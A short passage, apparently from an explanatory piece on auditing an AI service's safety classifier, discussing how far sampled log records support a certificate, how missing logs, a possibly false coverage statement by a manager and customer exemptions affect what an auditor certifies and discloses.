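The 2,100 genuine records support 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.15% of *logged* requests had invented scores. The certificate should not apply that figure to the 21,000 requests missing from the log.

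Whether the auditor can use the word "except" in the conclusion depends on why the gap occurred. If the engineer made an honest mistake, the auditor can reasonably describe the gap and certify the rest. If a manager knew about the three servers but still signed a statement that the classifier covered every request, the auditor would have to doubt every other record that manager controlled and should refuse to issue the certificate.

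The names of exempt customers can stay in a confidential annex for the developer and the regulator. The number of exemptions and their share of traffic should be public, since a customer could otherwise mistake a service that exempts half its traffic for one that exempts almost none.
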